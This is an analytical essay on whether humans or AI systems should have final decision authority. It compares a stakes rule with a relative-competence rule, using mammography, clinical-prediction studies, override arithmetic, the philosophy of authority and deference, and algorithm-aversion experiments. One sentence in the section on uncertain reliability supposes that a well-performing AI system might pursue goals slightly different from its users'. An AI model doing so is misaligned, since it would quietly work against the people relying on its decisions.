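# Who Should Have the Final Say, Human or AI: Deciding by Stakes or by Relative Competence

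## Who has the final say, and what stakes and competence mean

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, rather than just advise on it. Doctors, judges and probation officers increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems or simpler statistical formulas that assess the same cases, and when the person and the machine reach different conclusions, one has to prevail. One common answer is that people should decide whatever matters most. Another is that whichever party makes fewer mistakes should decide. These answers seldom conflicted while people were the better judges of important cases, but they do now because on some tasks AI systems have measurably better records than the professionals who would otherwise decide.

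Suppose a radiologist and an AI system read the same mammogram and disagree about two findings. The AI system rates a small cyst harmless, while the radiologist would like another scan in six months. A mistake here would mean an unnecessary appointment or a short delay in noting something that rarely matters. The AI system also scores a faint shadow as a probable cancer, while the radiologist reads it as normal tissue. The hospital has checked past readings against what later happened to the patients, and the AI system has been wrong less often than the radiologists on both kinds of finding.

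Under authority by stakes, the hospital can let the AI system's reading of the cyst stand, but the radiologist decides about the shadow, because a life may depend on it. Under authority by relative competence, the AI system's reading stands for both, and the argument for this is stronger for the shadow, where each additional error does more harm. The philosophers Bishop and Trout take this second view, holding that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to hand the caseload to a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out.

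If the radiologist instead makes fewer errors than the AI system, both rules let the radiologist decide about the shadow. The rules may still differ over the cyst, since a hospital following the stakes rule might leave it to a slightly less accurate AI system to save time, but the stakes there are low. The rules conflict over the shadow only when the AI system is more accurate, and anyone who still wants the radiologist to decide in that case needs a reason other than the radiologist's average accuracy.

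Such a record is realistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) covers 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. An AI system working alone flagged 261 of the 379 cancers and raised 15 false alarms. The radiologists who had originally screened the women flagged 241 and raised 17 false alarms. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which the AI system and the radiologists found cancers, but the AI system would have recalled 7.1% of women for further tests, compared with the 22.5% the radiologists recalled.

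### Ways of sharing a decision

A hospital has at least four options. A human can decide alone, without seeing any AI output. The AI system can advise, so that the radiologist sees its score and then decides. The AI can decide unless a person overrides it. Or the AI can decide alone. A person can reject the AI's answer under both the second and third options, but if that person is busy and does nothing, the second leaves the case undecided while the third puts the AI's reading into effect.

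People can also supply the evidence and leave the decision to a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe life insurers working this way. The examining physician provides data and a recommendation, but if the recommendation conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the finding.

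An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's output. Deference, its opposite, means acting on another party's judgement instead of one's own, or giving theirs more weight. An override is discretionary when the human chooses to make it in a particular case, as the radiologist would by dismissing the shadow.

Phrases such as "mandated human override" can refer to three different requirements. A law may require that a human be able to override the system, but that power can go unused for years without anyone breaking the law. A rule may instead require a named person to sign off every case, which guarantees a signature but not independent judgement, since the person may agree each time. Or a hospital may require a biopsy for every lump above a certain size, whatever the AI score. This is a required override, but nobody exercises judgement on the individual patient, because whoever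 wrote the rule decided all such cases in advance. It is what Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, calls a mechanical rule, a step-by-step procedure for turning data into a decision, like the income threshold for a tax credit. Evidence that professionals override badly when left to choose is therefore not evidence against required overrides, and the success of a required override is not evidence for professional discretion.

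### What "high stakes" covers

Stakes are how much is lost if the decision is wrong, including whether the loss can be undone. The cyst and the shadow differ in the size of the possible loss. They also differ in reversibility, since a needless biopsy heals in weeks, while a missed cancer may or may not show up on the next scan while doctors can still treat it. When people can easily reopen a decision, the "final" say is provisional, and giving it to the wrong party does limited damage. A moderate but irreversible loss may therefore deserve more caution than a larger, reversible one.

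The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. A reader of scans, human or AI, can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and a reader that is better at avoiding one of these errors is often worse at avoiding the other. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) covers 2,257 screening examinations that had led radiologists to recall the woman for further assessment. Using an AI system's scores would have cut the share of women with a false alarm from 89.9% to 62.0%, but also the share of cancers caught from 96.7% to 91.1%. Deciding which reader is more competent therefore requires deciding how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer.

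The comparison can be written down. If *p* is the share of patients who have the disease, *m* the share of those whom a given party misses, and *f* the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags, then that party's expected cost per patient is

*p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm).

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) includes a study of 8,138 emergency patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the lung. About 7% of them had one. The doctors' own estimates caught 71% of the clots and correctly cleared 69% of the patients without one. A simple checklist caught 96% of the clots but cleared only 25% of the patients without one. Per thousand patients, the checklist would miss about 3 clots, compared with 20 for the doctors, but would send about 410 more people without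 a clot for tests. The checklist is the better decider if a missed clot is worse than about 24 needless work-ups, and the doctors are better if it is not.

So stakes matter under the competence rule too, because they determine how much harm each kind of error would do, and the decision goes to the party whose errors are expected to do less harm in total. Defenders of the rule deny only that high stakes are in themselves a reason to prefer the human.

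### Average accuracy and the case at hand

Relative competence is how the error rates of the human and the AI compare on the same kind of case, a condition that is easy to overlook. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, an AI system reads 92% correctly and a radiologist 90%. On the 900 ordinary scans, the AI system is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 91%. On the other 100, from women with breast implants, the AI system is right 65% of the time and the radiologist 81%. The AI system is more accurate overall, but a hospital that let it read the implant scans instead of the radiologist would get 16 more of those 100 scans wrong.

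Sorting cases more finely helps, but there is no natural place to stop. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's chance of dying within a year. Insurers have plenty of data on white men aged 75. Taking into account his damaged heart valve raises the probability, adding that he walks five miles a day and no longer smokes lowers it, and adding his thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is correct for its group, or reference class. An old recommendation is to use the narrowest class that still has enough members to give a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, and ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 classes. For a sufficiently unusual patient, neither the radiologist nor the AI system has a useful track record.

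Some critics went further and said that group rates have no bearing on an individual. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group with an 80% reoffending rate does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or will not reoffend, for reasons in his own life. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The choice is obvious even though the prisoner will pull the trigger only once. They seem right that the odds matter in a single case, but their example leaves open which odds apply when a patient belongs to several classes at once. A doctor who says "this patient is different" is often making a claim about which odds apply.

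### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

The research behind the competence rule is older than AI as a field. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the informal judgement of trained people with formulas that combined the same facts mechanically. Recht explains that Meehl deliberately limited the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and data that a machine could read, and that he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

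Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show how simple the formulas were. One used two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, to forecast the grades of 162 university freshmen. Counsellors had both numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The two methods' forecasts correlated equally well with women's actual grades (about 0.70), but the formula's correlated better with men's (0.45 against 0.35). In a study of Illinois parolees, the formula was a tally of 21 facts. Two prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally when they predicted success (85% and 80% correct, against 76%) and much less accurate when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%).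 In a third study, which bears on the advisory arrangement, counsellors who saw the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was of borderline statistical significance.

Meehl cautioned that nearly every study concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, in which the formula never had more information than the human. They counted a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50% as a clear win, and found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were about level. The eight studies favouring the clinician had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found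 that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

Much of this evidence is old. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues warned in 2021 that two thirds of the studies behind earlier reviews of criminal risk assessment dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89% had serious flaws. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues pooled only direct comparisons, from 31 studies with 45,673 judgements, and still found the tools significantly better than unstructured judgement at predicting violent, sexual and general offending.

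Medical diagnosis is the exception. Across 46 comparisons, Sanders and colleagues found none in which a diagnostic rule both missed a smaller proportion of cases than doctors and cleared more patients. In 36 the proportion missed was similar, and in 8 the rule did worse. Most of these were simple statistical rules, so the result is weak evidence about modern image-reading systems, but it does show that formulas are not always better than human judgment.

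Recht argues that the formulas' success is close to a matter of definition. If predictions are scored on average results and people with identical recorded data must be treated alike, the best approach is to choose the prediction for each group of identical records that suits the group's actual rate of outcomes. Statistical methods are designed to find those rates. The argument is sound when the formula has the right rates and the human has the same data. But a real formula may have the wrong rates, and Recht stresses that rates go out of date as populations change. The argument also doesn't explain why clinicians with *more* data than the formula so often failed to beat it.

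Meehl's best-known example is about a human who has extra data. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but an observer learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. The observer should overrule the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare. The radiologist is in the same position if they know that the patient had surgery last month exactly where the AI system, given only the image, reports a shadow. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds of them. As Recht notes, though, language models can now process detailed health records, so fewer of these facts are available only to the human.

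Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but resist the conclusions professionals draw from it. Anyone can verify that a person is in a hip cast, and everyone agrees that it will keep that person home for the evening. But when a parole board sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its effect are uncertain. Clinicians' overrides must also have been wrong more often than right overall, because the clinicians were less accurate than the formulas and the two could differ in accuracy only where they disagreed. However, that total combines overrides based on exceptional facts, like a broken leg, with cases in which the clinician weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Poor results in the second group may obscure good results in the first. If so, telling clinicians never to override would make them less accurate. In that case, Grove and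 Meehl advised overriding rarely and only on clear-cut facts, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides improve accuracy.

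## The case for letting the more accurate party decide

The argument for the competence rule is short enough to write down. Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, no matter who makes it. If the AI errs at rate *a* and the human at rate *h*, the expected loss per case is *La* when the AI decides and *Lh* when the human does. Choosing the human therefore costs an extra

*L*(*h* − *a*)

per case. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the human 20%, that comes to €10 when a mistake costs €100, and €100,000 when a mistake costs €1 million. Raising the stakes enlarges the AI's advantage but cannot reverse it, because the error rates alone determine whether the difference is positive or negative.

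Fear of disaster is also a reason to let the AI decide. A hospital may reasonably think one catastrophic loss is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. The more it fears such a loss, the more reason it has to choose the AI, because in any single case the possible loss is the same whoever decides, and the AI makes it less likely.

The same arithmetic explains why it used to make sense to reserve important decisions for people. If an expert's time adds *c* to the cost of each case, having the expert decide is worthwhile when *L*(*a* − *h*) is greater than *c*. While people made fewer mistakes than machines, this was true for large losses but not small ones, so it made sense to assign experts to cases according to the stakes. Once the AI makes fewer mistakes, *a* − *h* is negative, and no loss is large enough to justify the extra cost.

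Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the error rates are known, that having a person decide has no value beyond the mistakes that person avoids, and that the error rates stay the same as the stakes rise. But a radiologist may well read a scan more carefully when a life depends on it. A hospital can allow for that by comparing the radiologist and the AI on grave cases only, but it then needs enough grave cases with known outcomes to estimate the rates.

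### When an override pays

So far this section has compared a human who decides everything with an AI that decides everything. In many workplaces, the AI's answer stands unless a person overrides it. The result then depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, as well as on each one's error rate.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is wrong in 100 of them, the human is wrong in 200, and both are wrong in 30.

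| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 730 | 170 |
| **AI wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The human and the AI disagree in 240 cases, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. The human is right in 70 of these cases, or 29%. If the human overrides the AI at every disagreement, there are 200 errors, the same number as without the AI, compared with 100 if the human never overrides. If the human could override in only those 70 cases, 30 errors would remain, because in those 30 cases both give the same wrong answer.

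Override precision is the share of overrides in which the human was right and the AI wrong. If a person overrides *k* times with precision *q*, the overrides remove *kq* errors and introduce *k*(1 − *q*) new ones. The total number of errors therefore changes by

*k*(1 − 2*q*),

which is a reduction only if *q* is above one half. Forty overrides picked at random from the 240 disagreements would have a precision of about 29% and add about 17 errors. Forty overrides with a precision of 60% would remove 8.

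A human who is usually wrong when the two disagree can still improve on the AI by choosing carefully when to override. Suppose a radiologist overrides the AI only when certain, and is right in 35 of 50 cases. The total falls to 80 errors, fewer than either makes alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is what most people hope for when they put a professional in charge of an AI system.

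That is a lot to hope for, though. In this example, the radiologist felt certain in half of the 70 disagreements where the AI was wrong, and in only 9% of the 170 where the AI was right. To break even, a person has to be about 2.4 times as likely to override when right as when wrong, because there are 2.4 times as many chances to override wrongly. The requirement gets stricter as the AI improves. If a better system cut the 70 cases to 17 and nothing else changed, the person would have to be 10 times as likely to override when right as when wrong. Some overrides would still be correct, but the person would have to be much better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

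A hospital can measure override precision by recording each override and checking what later happened to the patient. This is easier for some overrides than others. If a radiologist orders a biopsy that the AI rated unnecessary, the laboratory result shows within days whether the override was correct. But if the radiologist dismisses a warning from the AI, the patient may go home without further tests, and a missed cancer might not be found for years.

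### When one kind of error is worse

The one-half threshold assumes that both errors cost the same. Let *C*₁ be the cost of the AI error that an override avoids and *C*₂ the cost of the human error that it may introduce. An override saves *C*₁ with probability *q* and loses *C*₂ with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worth making if

*q* > *C*₂ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless test. If the AI clears a scan and the radiologist wants a test anyway, the test is worth doing when the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. The radiologist can be wrong in 19 of 20 such overrides and still do about as much good as harm. If the radiologist orders tests for 100 patients whose scans the AI cleared, and 10 of the tests find cancer, the overrides prevent 10 missed cancers and add 90 needless tests. Counting errors alone would make the overrides look like a failure,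 because there are 80 more errors, but the total harm falls by the equivalent of 110 needless tests.

If instead the AI flags a probable cancer and the radiologist wants to dismiss it, the harms of the two errors swap places and the threshold becomes 20/21, or about 95%. This was the disagreement over the faint shadow, which authority by stakes leaves to the radiologist. Given these harms, dismissing the AI's flag is the override that needs the most justification. Making both errors ten times as harmful would leave the thresholds at 5% and 95%, because they depend on the ratio of the two harms and not on the size of the stakes.

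Defenders of the competence rule have a reply to the argument that the 5% figure supports letting radiologists order extra tests. Many AI systems produce a score, and the hospital chooses the cutoff above which it recalls the patient. If the score is an accurate probability of cancer, the best cutoff under the same weighting of the two errors is also 1/21. A hospital that worries about missed cancers can lower the cutoff to that level, and the AI will then flag every woman whose risk is above about 5%. A radiologist who orders more tests merely out of caution would then be counting the same caution twice. To justify an override, the radiologist would need information that the AI lacked and that raises the woman's risk above 5%.

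The reply works only if the hospital can move the cutoff and the scores match its patients' real risk. The supplier may have fixed the cutoff, or a score of 5% may correspond to a real risk of 12% at this hospital. In the study of recalled women described earlier, a lower cutoff would have let the AI system catch more of the cancers it missed, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Whether the system could have caught as many cancers as the radiologists and still raised fewer false alarms than they did depends on how quickly its false alarms increase as the cutoff falls. A fair comparison would set the radiologists against the AI at the cutoff that suits how the hospital weighs missed cancers against false alarms, which may not be the cutoff at which the AI was tested.

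### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

Philosophers had a version of this argument before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the normal justification thesis. It holds that someone has legitimate authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than trying to work out for yourself what those reasons require. A radiologist already has reason to find cancers and to spare healthy women needless tests. If following the AI's readings would help the radiologist do both better, the thesis supports following them. Raz was writing about people and governments, so applying his thesis to AI extends it by analogy.

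Raz later added an independence condition, under which the thesis justifies authority only over matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is an exception, since most people would rather make their own choice, even a bad one, than have an expert make a better one for them.

This condition concerns whose decision it is, and a large possible loss doesn't settle that. Defenders of the stakes rule therefore can't rely on it just because many decisions that people want to make for themselves are also very important. A woman deciding whether to have a mastectomy has a strong claim to decide for herself, even if somebody else could better predict which choice she would regret. The radiologist reading her scan has no similar claim, because a wish to decide personally counts for little against the patient's interest in a correct reading,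 and for less as her illness becomes more serious.

Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on, rather than be added to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view about belief, called preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how this view would apply to AI systems that are reliably better than their users in some field. Under "AI Preemptionism", a user who recognises such a system should believe what it reports and stop relying on their own reasons for or against. The main support for this is the track-record argument. If the system is right more often than the user, any compromise between their views risks pulling the user away from the more accurate answer. In the 1,000 cases above, a human who sided with their own view in a random half of the disagreements would make 150 errors,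 compared with the AI's 100.

Lange rejects AI Preemptionism on three grounds. The AI may lack a relevant fact that the user has, and its good record may lead the user to assume it has already considered everything. The AI also gives few signs of trouble, such as hesitation or an obviously bad argument, that would help people notice when they are trusting an unreliable source. Finally, a doctor who adopts an AI's unexplained diagnosis gives up their own medical reasons and gets no others in return.

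The alternative is a total-evidence view, in which the user gives the AI's output substantial weight but combines it with everything else they know. Suppose the AI puts the probability of cancer at 10%. The radiologist also knows a fact about the patient that was not available to the AI, and that is four times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If the fact is otherwise unrelated to what the scan shows, the odds of cancer rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A strict preemptionist would stay at 10%. The total-evidence view gives the better answer here, and random compromise is a poor model of what a careful doctor does.

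In the same example, weighing goes wrong if the AI has already taken the fact into account. The right figure is then 10%, and a radiologist who raises it to 31% has counted the fact twice. This mistake is hard to avoid with an opaque system, because the radiologist can't easily find out what the score already includes.

Lange's rule permits fewer overrides than the phrase "total evidence" suggests. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations: the question is outside the field in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not account for. A less accurate radiologist's disagreement is therefore not enough by itself to justify an override. The fourth exception generalizes Meehl's broken leg, and Grove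 and Meehl's warning about broken legs applies to it too, because a professional who wants to override the system can nearly always find something it did not account for.

A radiologist with good reason to reconsider the AI's reading should not always be allowed to override it, because the radiologist may still be more likely than the AI to be wrong. A hospital can use the thresholds for *q* to test whether overrides that cite, say, recent surgery are right often enough to be worth allowing. The dispute is also about what to believe, so neither side's position settles who should have decision authority. For example, a physician who examines a life insurance applicant can still disagree with the actuarial finding after the company has acted on it. Lange does argue for human oversight, but the argument depends on people noticing what the AI has missed, and it would apply to trivial decisions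 as much as to grave ones.

### The dispute in medicine

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, applies the competence rule to much of a doctor's work. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: drawing out relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI working alone to provide better care in these "cognitive" functions than doctors working with or without AI. They partly disagree with the physician Robert Wachter, who had predicted that AI-aided doctors would provide the best care and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class".

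The claim about doctors working with AI goes further than the expected-loss argument. A system can beat doctors without beating doctors who use it, as the radiologist with 50 well-chosen overrides showed. Emanuel and colleagues must also show that doctors' actual overrides do more harm than good, and they rely on reviews of experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports two explanations they offer for why overrides might do so. The first is that people, and highly trained experts most of all, tend to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to correct it.

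The essay has substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, a few recent studies found doctors equal to or better than AI, and language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. AI also can't perform surgery or deliver a baby. Its forecast is that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" real-world clinical workflows by 2030.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in that forecast. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Their interests matter for how the studies were selected and interpreted, which involves judgement, so readers have good reason to go back to the original results. The algebra is unaffected, and anyone can check it.

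The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, disagreed publicly. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he asked whether someone with chest pain would "really want to go to the ER and be treated by an LLM." This is an appeal to stakes, but by the expected-loss argument, a patient with chest pain has more reason than a patient with a rash to want whoever is less often wrong, because they have more to lose from a wrong diagnosis. The example is persuasive partly because emergency care also involves examining, monitoring and physically treating the patient, which the essay does not propose to hand over to AI.

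Whyte's other objections do not depend on stakes. One was that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Another, which Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, cites from a *Wired* interview, was that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations, not blinded experiments. That criticism questions the error rates themselves, and if it is right, the competence rule has less evidence to rely on than the essay suggests. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, gives a related reason for caution from medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which is that doing better on a task does not guarantee better outcomes for patients.

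The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, had already taken the opposite position. In *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024), it held that AI should enhance human intelligence and leave doctors' decision-making in place. The ACP kept to this view in an ethics paper published two weeks after the essay appeared. As quoted by RheumNow, the paper holds that using AI to support a doctor's decision should "respect and promote — not replace" the doctor's independent clinical judgement.

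The AMA, the ACP and four other medical bodies then issued a joint statement on 30 September. It named nobody and came a day after the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", so it was not simply an answer to the essay. Littrell reports that the six groups said doctors evaluate patients in context, ask questions, exercise judgement and take responsibility for the care they provide. Some of these reasons concern accuracy, since a doctor who asks the right question may learn something the AI doesn't know. Responsibility is a different kind of reason, which could justify keeping a doctor in charge even if the doctor made more mistakes.

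In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) concedes more to the essay than the medical bodies do. Wachter expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, a skill many doctors had thought would remain human. The remaining disagreement is over how much of medicine lies outside diagnosis and the choice of treatment, and whether patients will keep valuing that work. Even if Wachter is right about this, it doesn't show that doctors should have the final say on a diagnosis.

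### Do people prefer humans when more is at stake?

If the expected-loss argument is correct, people should be most willing to use a more accurate algorithm when mistakes are most serious. Experiments suggest they are less willing in those cases. Preferring a human judge to an algorithm known to be more accurate is called algorithm aversion. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether it varies with the stakes.

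In one experiment, 143 students at a German university imagined running a business that provides a service, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should carry it out. Each student saw one of six services. Three were high-stakes: driving passengers, evaluating MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Every student learned that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack of ten, which contained seven winning cards if they had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the experts.

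The researchers had predicted that serious consequences would make people think harder and choose the algorithm more often. Instead, a smaller share of students chose it in the grave settings (50.7%) than in the trivial ones (70.8%; *p* = 0.014). By their choices, students gave up about 4.9 successes per hundred in the grave settings, compared with 2.9 in the trivial ones. Overconfidence can't explain this, because the students never judged a scan or a case file themselves. They chose between two other parties whose success rates they knew.

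However, the six services differ in much more than their stakes. Students may have doubted that a self-driving car outperforms a human driver, whatever the instructions said, but readily believed that a computer forecasts the weather well. The grave and trivial services were also less distinct than those labels suggest. On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated the gravity of choosing recipes at 7.9 on average, not far below the 8.7 they gave to criminal case files.

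Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, dealt with this problem by keeping the task the same. They told 150 students that a company faced a complex decision and could follow either an experienced management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a computer program, which was right 70% of the time. Half the students read that the outcome would barely affect the company, and the other half that failure would be dramatic and might threaten the company's survival. In the low-stakes group, 17.3% of students chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% in the high-stakes group.

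This is a better design, but the result is less secure. The *p*-value was 0.056, slightly above the conventional 0.05 limit, and the pattern came entirely from the 99 business students. Among them, the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% to 36.2%. The published counts imply that among the other 51 students it fell, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. Those groups are too small to show a real reversal, but the fall makes it uncertain how far the finding extends beyond business students.

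Participants' own pay did not vary with the stakes in either experiment. Choosing the human cost a student 40 cents on average in the first study and 10 cents in the second, whether the story was about a dull recipe or a bankrupt company. The results therefore show how people respond to a description of high stakes when choosing the human costs them almost nothing. Filiz and colleagues doubted that larger payments would have changed the outcome of the 2023 study, but neither experiment tested this.

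Earlier evidence is mixed. Filiz and colleagues describe a study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann in which people's distrust of algorithms varied with the type of task, and a survey in which people were less willing to use algorithms for diagnosing disease or assessing credit than for checking spelling or planning a route. But Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found no effect of stakes. Their participants read about an algorithm's mistake, such as one that wrongly deprived someone of a job contract or a loan, and the severity of the consequences made no difference to how strongly they demanded that somebody improve the algorithm. This result doesn't directly contradict the two German experiments, because demanding improvements is different from choosing a human instead, and the participants did not know the algorithm to be the more reliable option.

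A doctor who rejects an AI system's advice in a grave case may also have a reason the students lacked, which is fear of liability. Littrell quotes Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, on AI recommendations that differ from standard care. If the doctor follows such a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the doctor has by definition departed from the standard of care and may be liable. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gains no legal advantage either. The law therefore increases what the doctor personally stands to lose by following a mistaken AI more than what the doctor stands to lose by mistakenly overriding it. This lowers the doctor's threshold for overriding below what the patient's interests would justify, most of all for the injuries that lead to the largest claims.

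## The case for human decision when AI reliability is uncertain

The expected-loss argument treats the AI's error rate as known, but a hospital can only estimate it from past cases, and the estimate may be wrong for future ones. Defenders of human authority can therefore accept the algebra and argue that the estimate is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Grave cases tend to be rare, so few appear in any test, and they are often unusual in other ways too. The AI's mistakes may also be more severe than a person's, occur everywhere the same system is used, or be impossible to undo. A system with an excellent record may still pursue something slightly different from what its users want.

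Each of these worries has its own remedy, and having a person decide is not always the best one.

### When the tested error rate may be wrong

Suppose that in tests an AI system errs 5% of the time and radiologists 10%. The hospital suspects that the AI does much worse on grave cases, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. Let *p* be the probability that its true error rate on grave cases is 50%. Otherwise the rate is 5%, as in the tests. The AI's expected error rate on a grave case is then

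0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.50*p* = 0.05 + 0.45*p*.

This is higher than the radiologists' 10% once *p* exceeds one ninth (about 11%). A hospital that is 85% sure the test result holds for grave cases should therefore leave those cases to the radiologists, even though the AI made half as many mistakes in the tests.

This calculation does not include how bad a mistake would be, so high stakes favour the radiologist only if they come with a higher *p*, which depends on how unfamiliar the case is. A common cancer on an ordinary scan is grave but familiar, and screening programmes have thousands of examples to test the AI on.

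Testing can lower *p* quickly when grave cases are available. Suppose the hospital starts with *p* at 30%, and the AI then reads five grave cases correctly. A system that errs half the time would do this only 3% of the time, compared with 77% for a system that errs 5% of the time, so *p* falls to about 2%. Smaller weaknesses are harder to rule out. If the feared error rate is 15% instead of 50%, the same five correct readings lower *p* only from 60% to 46%. Tests also have to use cases that have already occurred. The precautionary argument is strongest when the next grave case is of a new kind, because good results on old cases are then weak evidence of how the AI will perform.

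The same reasoning has more dramatic effects when the estimated risk is tiny. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculation that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

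A developer may claim that a system will fail disastrously once in a billion uses. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument for this claim is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the developer's estimate. The same doubt would hardly change an estimate of 10%. The developer's claim therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim that a system misreads 5% of scans. A second, independent safety argument would help, because both arguments would have to be flawed for the doubt to remain.

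One objection is that precaution could forbid almost anything if small doubts count whenever the possible loss is large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This answers the objection only for AI catastrophe. Someone who wants radiologists to keep the final say on a particular kind of scan still needs a reason to think *p* is above 11%.

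*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes organisations in high-stakes fields as already more cautious than the expected error rate requires, delegating only when they are highly confident that it is safe. A hospital might insist, for example, that the AI's error rate on serious cases be below 10% with 95% confidence. Meeting that standard would take 29 correct readings in a row, whereas ten would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. An organisation that learns only from the cases it delegates may never gather this evidence. A hospital can collect it without relying on the AI if it has the AI read scans, does not act on the readings, and later compares them with what happened to the patients.

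Comparing error counts can also mislead if the AI's errors are more harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 errors and the radiologists make 100. Each of the radiologists' errors does one unit of harm, as do 45 of the AI's, but the other five do 20 units each because the AI recommends something no trained person would consider. The AI then does 145 units of harm and the radiologists do 100. A test of 100 cases would have about a 60% chance of including none of these extreme errors. However, the simplest remedy may be a fixed limit on what the AI can order, such as a maximum dose, which would not restrict its other decisions.

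### Failures that happen together

A flaw in an AI system can affect every hospital that uses it, while a tired radiologist affects only one. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 sites, and each site makes one critical decision. In the first network, each site has an independent 5% chance of failing. In the second, all the sites run the same system, which has a 5% chance of failing at every site at once and otherwise doesn't fail at all.

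| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 50 | 50 |
| Most likely result | Between 37 and 63 failures | No failures |
| Chance of more than 100 failures | Less than one in a billion | 5% |
| Chance that all 1,000 sites fail | Practically zero | 5% |

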